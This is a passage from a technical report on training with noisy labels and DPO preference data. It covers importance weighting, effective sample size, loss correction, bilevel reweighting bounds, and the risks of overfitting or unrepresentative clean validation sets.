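A more familiar way to express the cost is the effective sample size. Suppose that losses have variance s² whatever their weights. The weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance s²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of k examples has variance s²/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²

For weights that average 1, this is close to n/E[w²], which ties it to the bound. Some patterns on 1,000 examples:

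| Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 |
| Half at 1, half at 0.5 | 900 |
| Ideal weights, 80 to 20 preference, flip rate 0.3 | 879 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 750 |
| 700 at 1, 300 at 0 | 700 |
| One at 100, 999 at 1 | 110 |

Reducing the weights of some examples lowers the effective sample size much less than greatly raising the weight of one. Halving the weight of every second example lowers it by a tenth, and removing 300 examples lowers it by only 300. Raising a single weight to 100 lowers it by 89 percent, because that example then supplies a large share of the average.

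The formula is a rule of thumb that survey statisticians also use. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. A weighting function that takes the loss as input breaks that assumption by design. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the result always lies between 1 and n, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance. The formula also ignores the quantity being averaged, although the same weights can work well for one average and very badly for another. It measures only variance, so 1,000 equally weighted examples have an effective sample size of 1,000 even if 300 of their labels are wrong.

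### The bias from wrong weights

Suppose training uses weights u in place of the ideal weights w. The clean risk is E[wℓ], the weighted objective estimates E[uℓ], and the difference is E[(w − u)ℓ]. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then

|E[wℓ] − E[uℓ]| ≤ B · E|w − u|

so the error in the risk is at most B times the mean absolute error of the weights. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, state this result along with a version for unbounded losses, which multiplies the root-mean-square error of the weights by the root-mean-square loss. The DPO loss has no upper limit, so the first version needs a limit on the implicit reward difference. If u_DPO, that difference, stays between −5 and 5, B is about 5.

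When both sets of weights average 1, the bound can be halved, because subtracting B/2 from the loss leaves E[(w − u)ℓ] unchanged and the shifted loss is never larger than B/2 in absolute value. The halved bound is sometimes exact. Suppose the labels are clear-cut (η is always 0 or 1) and the flip rate is 0.3. The ideal weights are then 1.43 for correct labels and 0 for flipped ones. Equal weights differ from these by 0.43 on 70 percent of examples and by 1 on the other 30 percent, an average of 0.6, so the halved bound for the error rate is 0.3. A perfect classifier has a clean error rate of 0 but disagrees with 30 percent of the noisy labels, so the bias is also 0.3.

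More noisy data will not reduce this bias. If the bias is at most b for every model, the model that minimises the weighted risk has a clean risk at most 2b above the best available. This bound can be pessimistic, because a distortion that preserves the ranking of models does not change which one is chosen. With a constant flip rate ε, the noisy error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε) times the clean one, so the same classifier minimises both, even without weighting. Constant flips can still bias DPO, because it also learns preference strengths.

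### When clipping and smoothing pay

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap c with c. It lowers the variance and adds bias, and the two bounds above show when the exchange is worth making. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most E[max(w − c, 0)] and one standard error is at most √(E[min(w, c)²]/n). Differentiating the sum with respect to c shows that raising the cap reduces the total until

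c = √(n · E[min(w, c)²])

With 10,000 examples, the cap is 100 times the root-mean-square clipped weight. Ideal weights for a flip rate of 0.3 stay far below it, so clipping them only adds bias.

Smoothing has the same problem in large samples. In the example with clear-cut labels, setting the weights halfway between the ideal ones and 1 lowers the bound on the standard error from 0.0120 to 0.0105 at n = 10,000, but the bias can reach 0.15. Such a tradeoff is worthwhile only when the sample is small or a few weights are enormous.

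Cortes and colleagues derive a bound for arbitrary weights with the same two parts, a bias and a term that grows with the second moment of the weights. They use it to motivate a smoothing method that groups examples by ideal weight and gives every example its group's average weight. The number of groups can range from one, which is unweighted training, to one per example, which is full importance weighting. In their two-dimensional test, the model learned faster with an intermediate number of groups, chosen by cross-validation, than with the ideal weights. Clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1 percent of weights, at which point it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. This matters for learned weights because nobody knows in advance which large ones are errors.

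### Correcting the loss instead

If the flip rates are known, there is a way to remove the bias without knowing η or q. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss with a combination of the losses for both labels. Let ℓ(y) be the loss if the label is y. For a constant flip rate ε below one half, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)]/(1 − 2ε)

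The coefficients are chosen so that the average of ℓ̃ over the random flip equals the loss on the true label. At ε = 0.3, ℓ̃ is 1.75 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. If the true label is +, the average is 0.7(1.75ℓ(+) − 0.75ℓ(−)) + 0.3(1.75ℓ(−) − 0.75ℓ(+)), which simplifies to ℓ(+). When the flip rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ differ, ℓ̃ is [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(+) − ρ₊ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) if the recorded label is +, and [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(−) − ρ₋ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) if it is −.

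Correcting the loss for flipped labels loosens the bound on excess clean risk by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at a flip rate ε of 0.3 and 5 at 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the clean risk of the model trained on the corrected loss exceeds the best in its class by at most a complexity term multiplied by this factor, plus a confidence term that shrinks as 1/√n. The confidence term needs the same factor, because the corrected loss covers a range 1/(1 − 2ε) wide when the original loss lies between 0 and 1.

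When labels are clear-cut, corrected losses can be compared directly with ideal weights. If two classifiers disagree on an input, one is right and the other is wrong, so their losses differ by 1 under clean labels. At a flip rate of 0.3, their corrected losses differ by 2.5, in the right direction 70 percent of the time and the wrong direction 30 percent. The mean difference is still 1, but the mean square is 6.25, so each noisy example is worth roughly 16 percent of a clean one. Under the ideal weights, the difference is 1.43 for correct labels and 0 for flipped labels. The mean square is then 1.43, so each noisy example is worth 70 percent of a clean one.

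The comparison is unfair because the two methods start from different information. The correction uses one number, ε. The ideal weights are zero on exactly the flipped examples, and anyone who could identify those could reverse their labels and keep the whole sample. Liu and Tao's formula does not require identifying the flipped examples, but it needs a good estimate of q. The 70 percent figure assumes the weights are already known and leaves out the effort of obtaining them.

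Results on a small dataset are consistent with the factor of 5 but don't confirm it. On a heart disease dataset with 270 examples, Natarajan and colleagues report 83 percent accuracy for the corrected logistic loss at a flip rate of 0.2 and 57 percent at 0.4. Most of the competing methods also deteriorated badly there, and the averages come from only three random splits. On an artificial dataset that a straight line can separate, the corrected loss reached 98.5 percent even at a flip rate of 0.4.

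They also found that accuracy changed little when the method used the wrong flip rates. This is less reassuring for preferences. If the true rate is 0.3 and the correction uses 0.2, training proceeds as if one sixth of the labels were still flipped. The best classifier is unchanged, but a pair with a clean preference of 80 percent is trained towards 70 percent.

The corrected logistic loss used in robust DPO stays convex in the model's score but has no lower bound. At ε = 0.3, the corrected loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the implicit reward difference grows, and its slope approaches −0.75. A loss with non-negative weights cannot fall below zero, which makes it the safer objective for a flexible model.

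### Weights that depend on the same noisy examples

All the bounds so far fail if someone chooses the weights after looking at the noisy examples. Suppose we have 10,000 correctly labelled examples, half positive and half negative, and a classifier that guesses at random. We give weight 2 to the 5,000 or so examples it gets right and weight 0 to the rest. The weighted error is then zero and the effective sample size is about 5,000, so Hoeffding's inequality would put the error rate below 3 percent, when it is actually 50 percent. The inequality doesn't apply here because it requires independent terms with weights chosen beforehand, and we chose these weights to exclude the classifier's mistakes.

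Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, study a learner with a large dataset from one source and a smaller one from the target. Their first bound holds for a fixed list of weights, and they warn against using it to choose the list. The standard fix is to make the bound hold for all possible lists at once, which adds an error term that grows with the logarithm of the number of lists. If every example has a free weight, that logarithm is proportional to the number of examples, n, so the added error does not shrink as n grows. A weighting function with far fewer parameters than examples adds much less error. As a rough estimate, suppose each weight or parameter can take 1,000 values and weighted losses lie between 0 and 1. With n = 50,000, the choice among weightings adds about 1.9 to the error bound for free weights and 0.14 for a function with 300 parameters.

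Awasthi and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all weights close to a reference list fixed in advance, including weights chosen from the data. One term in the bound is five times the total absolute difference between the normalised weights and the reference. For clear-cut labels with a flip rate of 0.3, the ideal weights differ from equal weights by 0.6 in total. If the reference is equal weights, this term is 3, while the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for a correction this large unless the reference is already close to the ideal weights.

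Most other recent results treat estimating the weights and training with them as separate steps, and add the errors from the two. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) adds a term for the mean absolute error of the weights to the bound of Cortes and colleagues. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) covers the case where the frequencies of the outcomes change. Its two errors depend on separate sample sizes, and the error from estimating the weights shrinks more slowly than the usual inverse square root of the sample size.

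Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use one part of the data to estimate weights and another to train the predictor. For functions of smoothness 2, halving the weight-estimation term in their rates takes 16 times as much data if the weights depend on 4 features, and 2⁵² times as much for 100 features. Their method therefore learns a short summary of the input first and estimates the weights from that, which works if the summary keeps everything relevant to the label.

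These rates do not transfer directly to noisy labels. Jiao and colleagues assume that only the mix of inputs changes, so they can estimate weights from unlabelled target inputs, which are usually plentiful. Label noise changes the labels, so the weights are estimated from the m examples in the clean set instead. Enabe and Provasi tested a bound for learned weights on real datasets, also assuming that only the inputs change. The bound fell short of its stated coverage in one case, which they trace to a shift in the labels.

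Splitting the data would also work for a weighting function trained on noisy labels. One would learn the function from the clean set and half of the noisy set, freeze it, and train the final model on the other half. Given the first half, the weights on the second are fixed in advance, so the bound of Cortes and colleagues applies again, with the bias from wrong weights added. The final model then trains on only half the noisy examples, and uneven weights may reduce the effective sample size further. Splitting doesn't work for methods with free weights, because a weight learned for one example can't be applied to another.

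## How far the result on the clean set can be trusted

A candidate model's average loss on the clean set equals its clean risk plus a sampling error. Choosing the model with the lowest average loss tends to select one whose sampling error is negative, so the chosen model's loss on the clean set is, on average, lower than its clean risk.

Choosing the model that scores best on the clean set can overstate its accuracy by several percentage points. If 290 models each guess at random which of two answers is better, a typical model gets 128 of 256 clean pairs right, give or take 8. The best of the 290 gets about 151 right, an accuracy of 59 percent, but its expected accuracy on new pairs is still 50 percent.

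Gradient search fits the sampling error in the clean set faster than random search does. Even if no small change to the weights would alter the clean risk, sampling error gives the clean-set loss a slight slope in every direction. If the slope along each of d directions has variance v/m, the steepest slope is about √(dv/m), while the best of T random directions has a slope of about √(2v log T/m). With d = 300 and T = 290, one gradient step lowers the clean-set loss about five times as much as the best of 290 random steps of the same length, and none of that improvement carries over to new examples.

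### Counting the candidates

The simplest bound applies when someone lists T weightings without looking at the clean set, trains one model with each, and keeps the model with the lowest clean-set loss. Bao and colleagues call this procedure cross-validation. They prove that, for a loss with range s,

expected validation gap ≤ s√(log T/(2m))

For example, combining 29 assumed flip rates with 10 caps on the weights gives a list of 290 weightings. With 256 clean examples and a loss range of 1, the bound is then 0.11. The coin-toss models have a gap of 0.09, close to the bound. Squaring the number of weightings raises the bound by only 41 percent, and the bound doesn't depend on how the models are trained. The list may also depend on the noisy set, so one can estimate noisy posteriors first and build the weightings from them.

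However, every candidate needs its own training run, and a few hundred candidates cover very little of a large space. Bao and colleagues consider weightings that are each described by d numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the loss changes with those numbers at a rate of at most L, the lowest clean-set loss among T draws is on average within L√d/T^(1/d) of the lowest possible. For 290 draws, this bound is 0.08L when d = 2, 0.48L when d = 4 and 17L when d = 300. Halving the bound for d = 300 would take 2³⁰⁰ times as many draws.

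A learned weighting function comes from a continuous range of possibilities, so the bound must again hold for all of them at once (uniform convergence). If each of the d parameters can take 1,000 values, as in the earlier estimate for the noisy set, log T in the formula becomes d log 1,000. The last three rows of the table use this count.

| Choice of weights | Logarithm of the number of candidates | Bound at m = 256 | Clean examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
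|---|---|---|---|
| 290 listed weightings | 5.7 | 0.11 | 280 |
| Two flip rates | 13.8 | 0.16 | 690 |
| Weighting function with 300 parameters | 2,070 | 2.0 | 104,000 |
| 50,000 free weights | 345,000 | 26 | 17 million |

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 gives no information. A few hundred clean examples are far too few for a useful bound on the 300-parameter function, although 300 parameters seemed manageable relative to 50,000 noisy examples. The clean examples are still enough for two flip rates. When two flip rates really do describe the noise, this is a reason to estimate them and compute the weights from a formula.

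Many weighting functions lead to almost the same trained model, so the count is a worst case and the real gap may be much smaller than the figures in the table. The count also applies only when one fixed function produces the final model. In online reweighting, the function changes during training and the model depends on the whole sequence, so after 290 updates the logarithm of the count could be 290 times as large. Freezing the last function and retraining the model from the beginning restores the smaller count.

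### Changing one clean example

Bao and colleagues' bound for gradient search depends instead on how strongly any single clean example can influence the result, which they call stability.

An algorithm is β-uniformly stable on validation if replacing one example in the clean set, with the noisy set unchanged, changes the resulting model's loss by at most β on every possible test example. The comparison averages over the algorithm's own random choices, and the bound must hold for every noisy set and every replacement.

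The first theorem states that the expected validation gap is then at most β. This gap is the expected difference between the model's loss on a fresh example z and its loss on a clean example z₁ that was used to choose the weights. Both examples come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves all averages unchanged. The expected loss on z therefore equals the expected loss on z₁ of a model trained with z in place of z₁. This makes the gap the expected difference between the losses on z₁ of two models whose clean sets differ in one example, which is at most β by definition.

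The second theorem bounds β when the outer problem uses stochastic gradient descent, with one randomly chosen clean example per step. Let T now be the number of outer steps. Let L limit how fast the loss on any example changes with the weights, and let γ limit how fast that slope itself changes. The step size at step t may be at most c/t, where c ≤ s/(2L²). Then

β = (2cL²/m) · [((Ts/(2cL²))^κ − 1)/κ + 1]

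κ = cγ′/(cγ′ + 1), with γ′ = (1 − 1/m)γ

The proof compares the two runs, which stay identical until one of them draws the example that differs. The chance that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/m. After that, each step can multiply the distance between the two sets of weights by up to 1 + cγ/t, and can add a little more if the differing example is drawn again. Because the step sizes shrink as 1/t, the product of these factors grows as a power of T rather than exponentially. Choosing t₀ to balance the chance of an early draw against the later growth in distance gives the exponent κ, which is between 0 and 1.

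At the largest permitted c, 2cL² equals s, and for a loss range of 1 the formula reduces to β = [(T^κ − 1)/κ + 1]/m. Bao and colleagues compare the two procedures at the same T, since a candidate in cross-validation and an outer step in gradient search each require one run of the inner problem:

| Bound | m = 256, T = 290 | m = 1,024, T = 290 | m = 256, T = 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of T candidates | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
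| Stability, κ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Stability, κ = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 5.7 |

The stability bound shrinks as 1/m and the bound for a fixed list as 1/√m, so gradient search has the better guarantee once the clean set is large enough. At T = 290, the clean set needs about 390 examples if κ is 0.5 and almost 12,000 if κ is 0.9. More outer steps favour the fixed list. With 256 clean examples, the stability bound exceeds 1 after roughly 420 steps at κ = 0.9 and 16,500 at κ = 0.5. Online reweighting takes one outer step per batch, so with 50,000 images in batches of 100 it reaches 16,500 steps in 33 passes through the data.

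The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A method with 50,000 free weights can be stable if it takes few, small steps, because it then has little opportunity to fit the clean set. If κ is 0.5 at the largest c, dividing c by ten lowers the bound at m = 256 and T = 290 from 0.13 to 0.005. But the whole search can then change the loss on any example by at most 0.31, and it may leave the weights close to where they started.

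### The number of inner steps

The third theorem bounds L and γ in terms of K, the number of gradient steps in the inner problem. If η is the inner learning rate and G is an upper bound on the curvature of the inner loss, L can grow like (1 + ηG)^K and γ like (1 + ηG)^(2K). This is because a small change to the weights slightly alters the first inner step, and each later step can magnify the difference. Bao and colleagues construct a one-parameter network for which L grows exponentially with K, so no bound that holds for all networks can rule out exponential growth in L.

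This growth limits the outer step size, because c can be at most s/(2L²). If ηG is only 0.01 and K is 512, L² can grow by a factor of about 27,000, and the upper limit on c shrinks by the same factor.

The bound is much tighter when the inner loss is convex. If η is also at most 2/G, an inner step never increases the distance between two models, and the gap grows at most like K². If the inner loss is strongly convex and η is at most 1/G, each step shrinks the distance, so the influence of early steps fades and the bound no longer depends on K. The loss is strongly convex for logistic regression on fixed features with a squared penalty on the parameters, but it is not convex for a neural network.

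Uniform convergence bounds are much less sensitive to inner training. They replace the continuous range of weighting functions with a finite grid, which must become finer in proportion to L, so the bound contains log L instead of L². If L grows as (1 + ηG)^K, log L grows only in proportion to K. Uniform convergence may therefore give the better guarantee when inner training is long and the weighting function is small.

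### Where the stability theorem departs from practice

Four conditions separate the theorem from the way people usually learn weights:

- Outer steps must shrink as 1/t. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this as a gap between their analysis and practice. They also analyse constant steps of size α that use the whole clean set, but that bound grows like (1 + αγ)^T. With αγ = 0.1, the factor reaches a trillion after 290 steps.
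- The loss must be bounded and smooth. The DPO loss has no upper limit unless the implicit reward difference has one. Common networks also contain units whose slope jumps at zero. Bao and colleagues point out that smooth substitutes for these units work well, and that a loss is automatically bounded if the parameters and inputs are.
- The result limits the average gap over many possible clean sets. A project has one clean set, and its gap can be well above the average.
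- The inner model restarts from the same initial parameters at every outer step. Online reweighting never restarts it, and *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) describes carrying the inner solution over as a widely used strategy, because it greatly reduces the number of inner steps.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022) removed the restart in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*. They follow the weights and the model together as both change. With one inner step per outer step, which resembles online reweighting, their bound is proportional to 1/m if both problems are strongly convex. Without convexity, the bound grows like T^κ/m, and the outer step size must again shrink as 1/t. More inner steps push the exponent κ towards 1. If κ is 0.5 with one inner step, their formula gives 0.9 with nine inner steps.

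For merely convex problems, their bound grows at least as fast as 2^(T/2). This is far worse than their bound for non-convex problems, because they restrict the step size to c/t only in the non-convex case. These theorems depend mainly on the shrinking steps, and no one has yet shown that ordinary training with roughly constant steps is stable in the same sense.

Ding and colleagues also object that the earlier proof treats the inner model as independent of the weights, although the model changes whenever the weights do. The objection seems mistaken, because Bao and colleagues define L for the loss after inner training, as a function of the weights, and their third theorem adds the effect that the weights have through the trained model.

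The newer bound is still difficult to apply to example weights. The clean loss depends on the weights only through the model, so a useful outer gradient has to pass through at least one training step. Ding and colleagues analyse a simpler outer gradient, taken at the current weights and model, and leave approximations of the full gradient to future work.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also carry the inner model over, but do not need a bounded loss. They measure how far the final weights and parameters move, on average, when one clean example changes. One version of their theorem also drops the limit on the slope of the outer loss. Their bounds still hold only in expectation, and the non-convex case still needs shrinking step sizes. With several inner steps, the non-convex bound contains a factor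 of 2^(T/2), which exceeds 10⁴³ after 290 outer steps.

Their summary of rates also assumes that the final loss on the clean set is of order 1/m. This is plausible for clear photographs, where a good model makes almost no mistakes. The assumption does not suit preference data, because even a perfect predictor has a substantial loss when people disagree. A clean-set loss close to zero would be a sign of overfitting there.

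### From the average gap to a single clean set

Bao and colleagues prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but only for deterministic algorithms that use the whole clean set at each outer step:

validation gap ≤ β + (2βm + s)√(log(1/δ)/(2m))

At m = 256, δ = 0.05 and s = 1, this high-probability bound gives 0.12 if β is 0.001 and 0.48 if β is 0.01. Its second term multiplies β by roughly √m, so the algorithm has to be much more stable for this bound to be small than for the bound in expectation to be small.

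Ding and colleagues reduce that √m to log m, but their bound has large constants. At m = 256, their multiplier of β is about 740, compared with about 40 for Bao and colleagues, and it becomes the smaller of the two only at around half a million clean examples. Their bound also includes a term without β that is already 1.36 at m = 256 for a loss between 0 and 1. Finally, their theorem requires stability for practically every random choice the algorithm can make, but their results for stochastic gradient descent establish stability only on average.

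*Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that is the smaller of two such expressions. One contains the size of the noisy set, and the other contains the size of the clean set and has the same form as the bound of Bao and colleagues. The paper's bound also grows with the number of inner and outer steps.

### When the inner problem has many solutions

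One theoretical advantage of restarting is that K steps from a fixed starting point, with the same random choices, produce exactly one model for each list of weights. If training instead continues from the previous model, which of the inner problem's many solutions it reaches depends on its history, and these solutions can perform differently on the clean set.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025) study this choice among inner solutions in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*. In the cautious version of the problem, the score for a list of weights is the worst clean-set loss among all models that minimise the training loss under those weights. Weights therefore cannot score well merely because training happened to end at a favourable solution.

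To approximate that worst case, Masiha and colleagues draw models at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training loss rises, and average the clean-set loss over the worst fraction of them. They report that this does better than several gradient-based alternatives on synthetic and real tasks. Their bound on the number of gradient evaluations is very loose, growing as the 27th power of the number of weights when the set of solutions is a curve. The bound is worse for solution sets with more dimensions, and they show that an exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable in the worst case. The cautious objective also does not remove selection bias, because the search still compares weights on the same m clean examples.

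### Overfitting the clean set in experiments

Bao and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 2,000 training images, 200 clean images and 1,000 test images. Each training label had a 50 percent chance of being replaced by a random wrong digit. Every training image had its own free weight, so there were ten times as many weights as clean images. The model was a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and the main results are averages over five runs.

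With many inner and outer steps, the loss on the 200 clean images kept falling while the test loss rose. With few steps, both losses stayed high. From 64 inner steps upwards, the validation gap grew with the number of inner steps. In three runs with an inner learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, overfitting didn't appear until 1,024 inner steps. These results fit a bound that depends on the number of inner steps K and the inner learning rate η through (1 + ηG)^K.

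The test supports the theory's qualitative predictions but not its numerical ones, because the outer learning rate was 10 and the theorem requires a tiny one that shrinks at every step. Random search over the same weights did not visibly overfit, but its loss was clearly higher on the clean images and also higher on the test set. When Bao and colleagues varied the number of clean images, m, from 10 to 1,000, random search's generalisation gap was roughly proportional to 1/√m, as the bound for a fixed list predicts.

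Overfitting can occur even with few parameters. In an artificial regression task with four outer parameters, ten training examples and two validation examples, gradient search and random search reached similar validation losses, but gradient search had a higher test loss.

The problem can also occur with a larger clean set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the digit test with 2,000 clean images and 2,000 noisy ones. With 32 inner steps per outer step, the test error began to rise after about 3,000 outer steps. They used different learning rates and batch sizes from the original test, so we can't tell from the two tests how much the extra clean images helped.

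Bao and colleagues also tried weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, in the inner problem, the outer problem, and both. It reduces L and γ in the inner problem and κ in the outer problem. In most of their tests, either penalty alone reduced overfitting. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone. Too strong a penalty could make training unstable.

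The formula suggests that the outer penalty helps most when the search is already fairly stable. With m = 256 and T = 290, the largest penalty coefficient the theorem allows, 1/c, lowers the bound from 0.13 to 0.03 if κ starts at 0.5, but only from 0.71 to 0.68 if κ starts at 0.9. In the digit test, the outer penalty also pulls every weight towards one half. A strong penalty therefore brings back unweighted training and the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

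### A second clean set

The most dependable guarantee comes from a second clean set that nobody uses for training, choosing weights or deciding when to stop. Because these examples played no part in producing the final model, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its accuracy on them. With 256 preference pairs, the measured accuracy lies within 8.5 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95 percent probability. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,600 pairs.

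This guarantee requires no model of the noise and holds for any network, number of weights and training schedule. But it requires trusted labels and pairs drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Because it only measures the result, it can't be used to predict whether weighting will work.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the least favourable accuracy, which is 50 percent. If the true accuracy is about 70 percent, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5.6 points with 256 pairs and 2 points with about 2,000. Comparing a weighted and an unweighted model on the same pairs can be more precise still, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10 percent of pairs, 256 pairs give a margin of about 4 points on that difference.

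Accuracy ignores the strength of preferences, which the DPO loss includes, but measuring the loss takes many more examples. With the earlier limit of ±5 on the implicit reward difference, the loss has a range of 5. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.42 for 256 pairs, and a margin of 0.02 would take about 115,000 pairs. A bound that uses the measured variance can give a smaller margin when large losses are rare.

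Setting aside a second set leaves fewer pairs for choosing weights. Splitting 512 verified pairs evenly raises the fixed-list bound for 290 candidates from 0.07 to 0.11, but measurements on the second half remain valid however aggressively the project optimised on the first. The project can reuse the second set a few times with only modestly wider margins if it allows for this in advance. For example, if it tests ten finished models on the same 256 pairs, each margin must widen from 8.5 to 10.8 points for all ten to hold at once. If developers change the weights in response to those scores and test again, the margins no longer hold, because the second set has then been used to choose the weights.

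## When the clean set is not representative

A second clean set can reveal a model's errors only where its own labels are correct. If the same checkers label both clean sets, following the same instructions, both sets contain the same kinds of mistake. The weights learned from the first set then push the model towards those mistakes, and making them raises the model's score on the second set.

### How errors in the clean set reach the policy

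For a given pair, let η′ be the probability that the clean set records y₁ as the better answer. If the checkers make mistakes, η′ differs from η. The outer problem only has the checkers' labels, so the argument behind the recovery theorem goes through with η′ in place of η. With unlimited data, the ideal weights satisfy

log(w₊/w₋) = logit η′ − logit q

Under ideal weighting, the inner solution u = logit q + log(w₊/w₋) equals logit η′, so it always reproduces the clean set's posterior η′. The noisy posterior q cancels, along with any evidence in the noisy set that the checkers were wrong. The recovery theorem of Qu and colleagues gives the true optimum only because they define the clean set's posterior with true labels.

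Suppose the checkers pick the wrong label 10 percent of the time, at random. A pair with η = 0.9 then has η′ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the target for u falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The average clean loss on the pair rises by only 0.025. But with β = 0.1, the policy's probability ratio of y₁ to y₂, relative to the reference model's, is about 900 times too small.

Whether weighting still helps depends on the noisy set's flip rate. At a rate of 0.3, the unweighted target is u = 0.66, so a weighted target of 1.52 removes a little over half of the error. At 0.05, the unweighted target is 1.82, so the weights make the policy worse.

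Unlike random mistakes, systematic ones can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose the checkers who label the clean set choose the longer answer in 20 percent of the cases where the shorter one is better, and never make the opposite mistake. If the shorter answer is better with probability 0.6, the checkers mark it as better with probability 0.48. A policy trained with ideal weights then learns to prefer the longer answer, even if the noisy labels were correct.

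If the clean set's error rate e is constant and known, one can recover η from η′ using η = (η′ − e)/(1 − 2e), or use the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues in the outer problem. One can estimate e by having a more careful panel recheck some of the clean examples. Rechecking 200 would estimate an error rate of 10 percent to within about 2 points, but the panel would miss errors caused by misconceptions it shares with the original checkers.

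### Wrong labels, skewed selection and missing examples

Wrong labels are one of three faults that can make a clean set unrepresentative. The project may also have selected the examples in a skewed way, or left out some kinds of example altogether. The premises of the recovery theorem exclude most of these faults, but not all:

| Fault in the clean set | Premise that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The labels in the clean set are the true ones |
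| Selection that depends on the label | Selection may depend on the pair but not on its clean label |
| A skewed mix of prompts or answers | None |
| Missing kinds of example | Every pair has some chance of entering the clean set |

A common form of label-dependent selection is to keep only the pairs on which two checkers agree. If each checker independently prefers y₁ with probability 0.8, they agree on y₁ 64 percent of the time and on y₂ 4 percent of the time, so η′ is 0.94 and the target for u exactly doubles, from 1.39 to 2.77. The policy becomes more confident than people are, even when every label is an honest judgement.

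A skewed mix of prompts in the clean set is harmless only if the model can fit each pair separately. For a restricted model, a clean set with three times as many prompts of one kind as it should have has the same effect as tripling the weights on that kind. Tripling the weights moved the shared prediction in the earlier example with two prompts.

If a kind of example is missing from the clean set, the set provides the outer problem with no direct evidence about that kind's weights, and the result depends on how the method extrapolates. Suppose the flip rate is 10 percent for chat prompts and 40 percent for coding prompts, and the clean set contains only chat. Then q = 0.58 implies η = 0.6 for a chat pair but η = 0.9 for a coding pair. A weighting function that can't distinguish the two kinds would correct both to 0.6, giving u = 0.41 for the coding pair instead of 2.20.

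Most generalisation bounds exclude all three faults by assuming that the clean set consists of independent, correctly labelled draws from the target distribution. Even then, a small set can miss a rare kind of example by chance. A kind that makes up 1 percent of the target distribution has about an 8 percent chance of being absent from a clean set of 256 examples. Qu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of building a representative clean set may partly explain why clean labels did not always help in their experiments.

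### Measuring the mismatch

Several bounds measure the distance between the noisy and clean distributions by their discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all models under consideration, between a model's expected losses on the two distributions.

For example, suppose there are two candidate rules for predicting which answer people prefer. "Choose the longer one" disagrees with 40 percent of the trusted labels but 20 percent of a crowd's labels, because the crowd favours longer answers. "Choose the one with a source" disagrees with 25 percent of the trusted labels and 30 percent of the crowd's. The discrepancy is the larger of the two differences, 0.20 and 0.05, so it is 0.20. If the second rule were the only candidate, the discrepancy would be 0.05.

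When labels flip at a constant rate ε and the clean labels are clear-cut, the difference is largest for a perfect classifier, where it equals ε. A flip rate of 0.3 therefore gives a discrepancy of 0.3 if the set of models includes a perfect classifier.

### Weighting whole sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give one weight to each source of data, such as an annotator or a website. Source j has nⱼ examples, total weight aⱼ and discrepancy dⱼ from the target distribution. The weights add up to 1, and B is the largest possible loss. For weights fixed in advance, the model θ̂ that minimises the weighted training loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

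R(θ̂) ≤ R* + 4ΣaⱼFⱼ + 2Σaⱼdⱼ + 6B√(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σaⱼ²/nⱼ)

Fⱼ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models' losses can follow random signs on the examples of source j. It is large for flexible models and small samples. The discrepancy term accounts for the error from using data from the wrong distribution, and more data from the same source won't reduce it. The last term is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, because each example in source j has weight aⱼ/nⱼ.

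Suppose the two sources are a representative clean set of 256 examples and a noisy set of 50,000, with B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the complexity term left out. Training on the clean set alone gives a bound of 0.56 above R*. With a discrepancy of 0.1, the best weighting puts 97 percent on the noisy set and lowers the bound to 0.24 above R*. Once the discrepancy exceeds 0.28, the best weighting puts nothing on the noisy set.

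Konstantinov and Lampert choose the weights by minimising a similar expression, using discrepancies estimated from the data. They leave out the complexity term because they expect it to be similar for all sources. This is reasonable in their experiments, where the sources are the same size. With 256 examples in the clean set and 50,000 in the other source, leaving out the term understates the risk of relying on the clean set.

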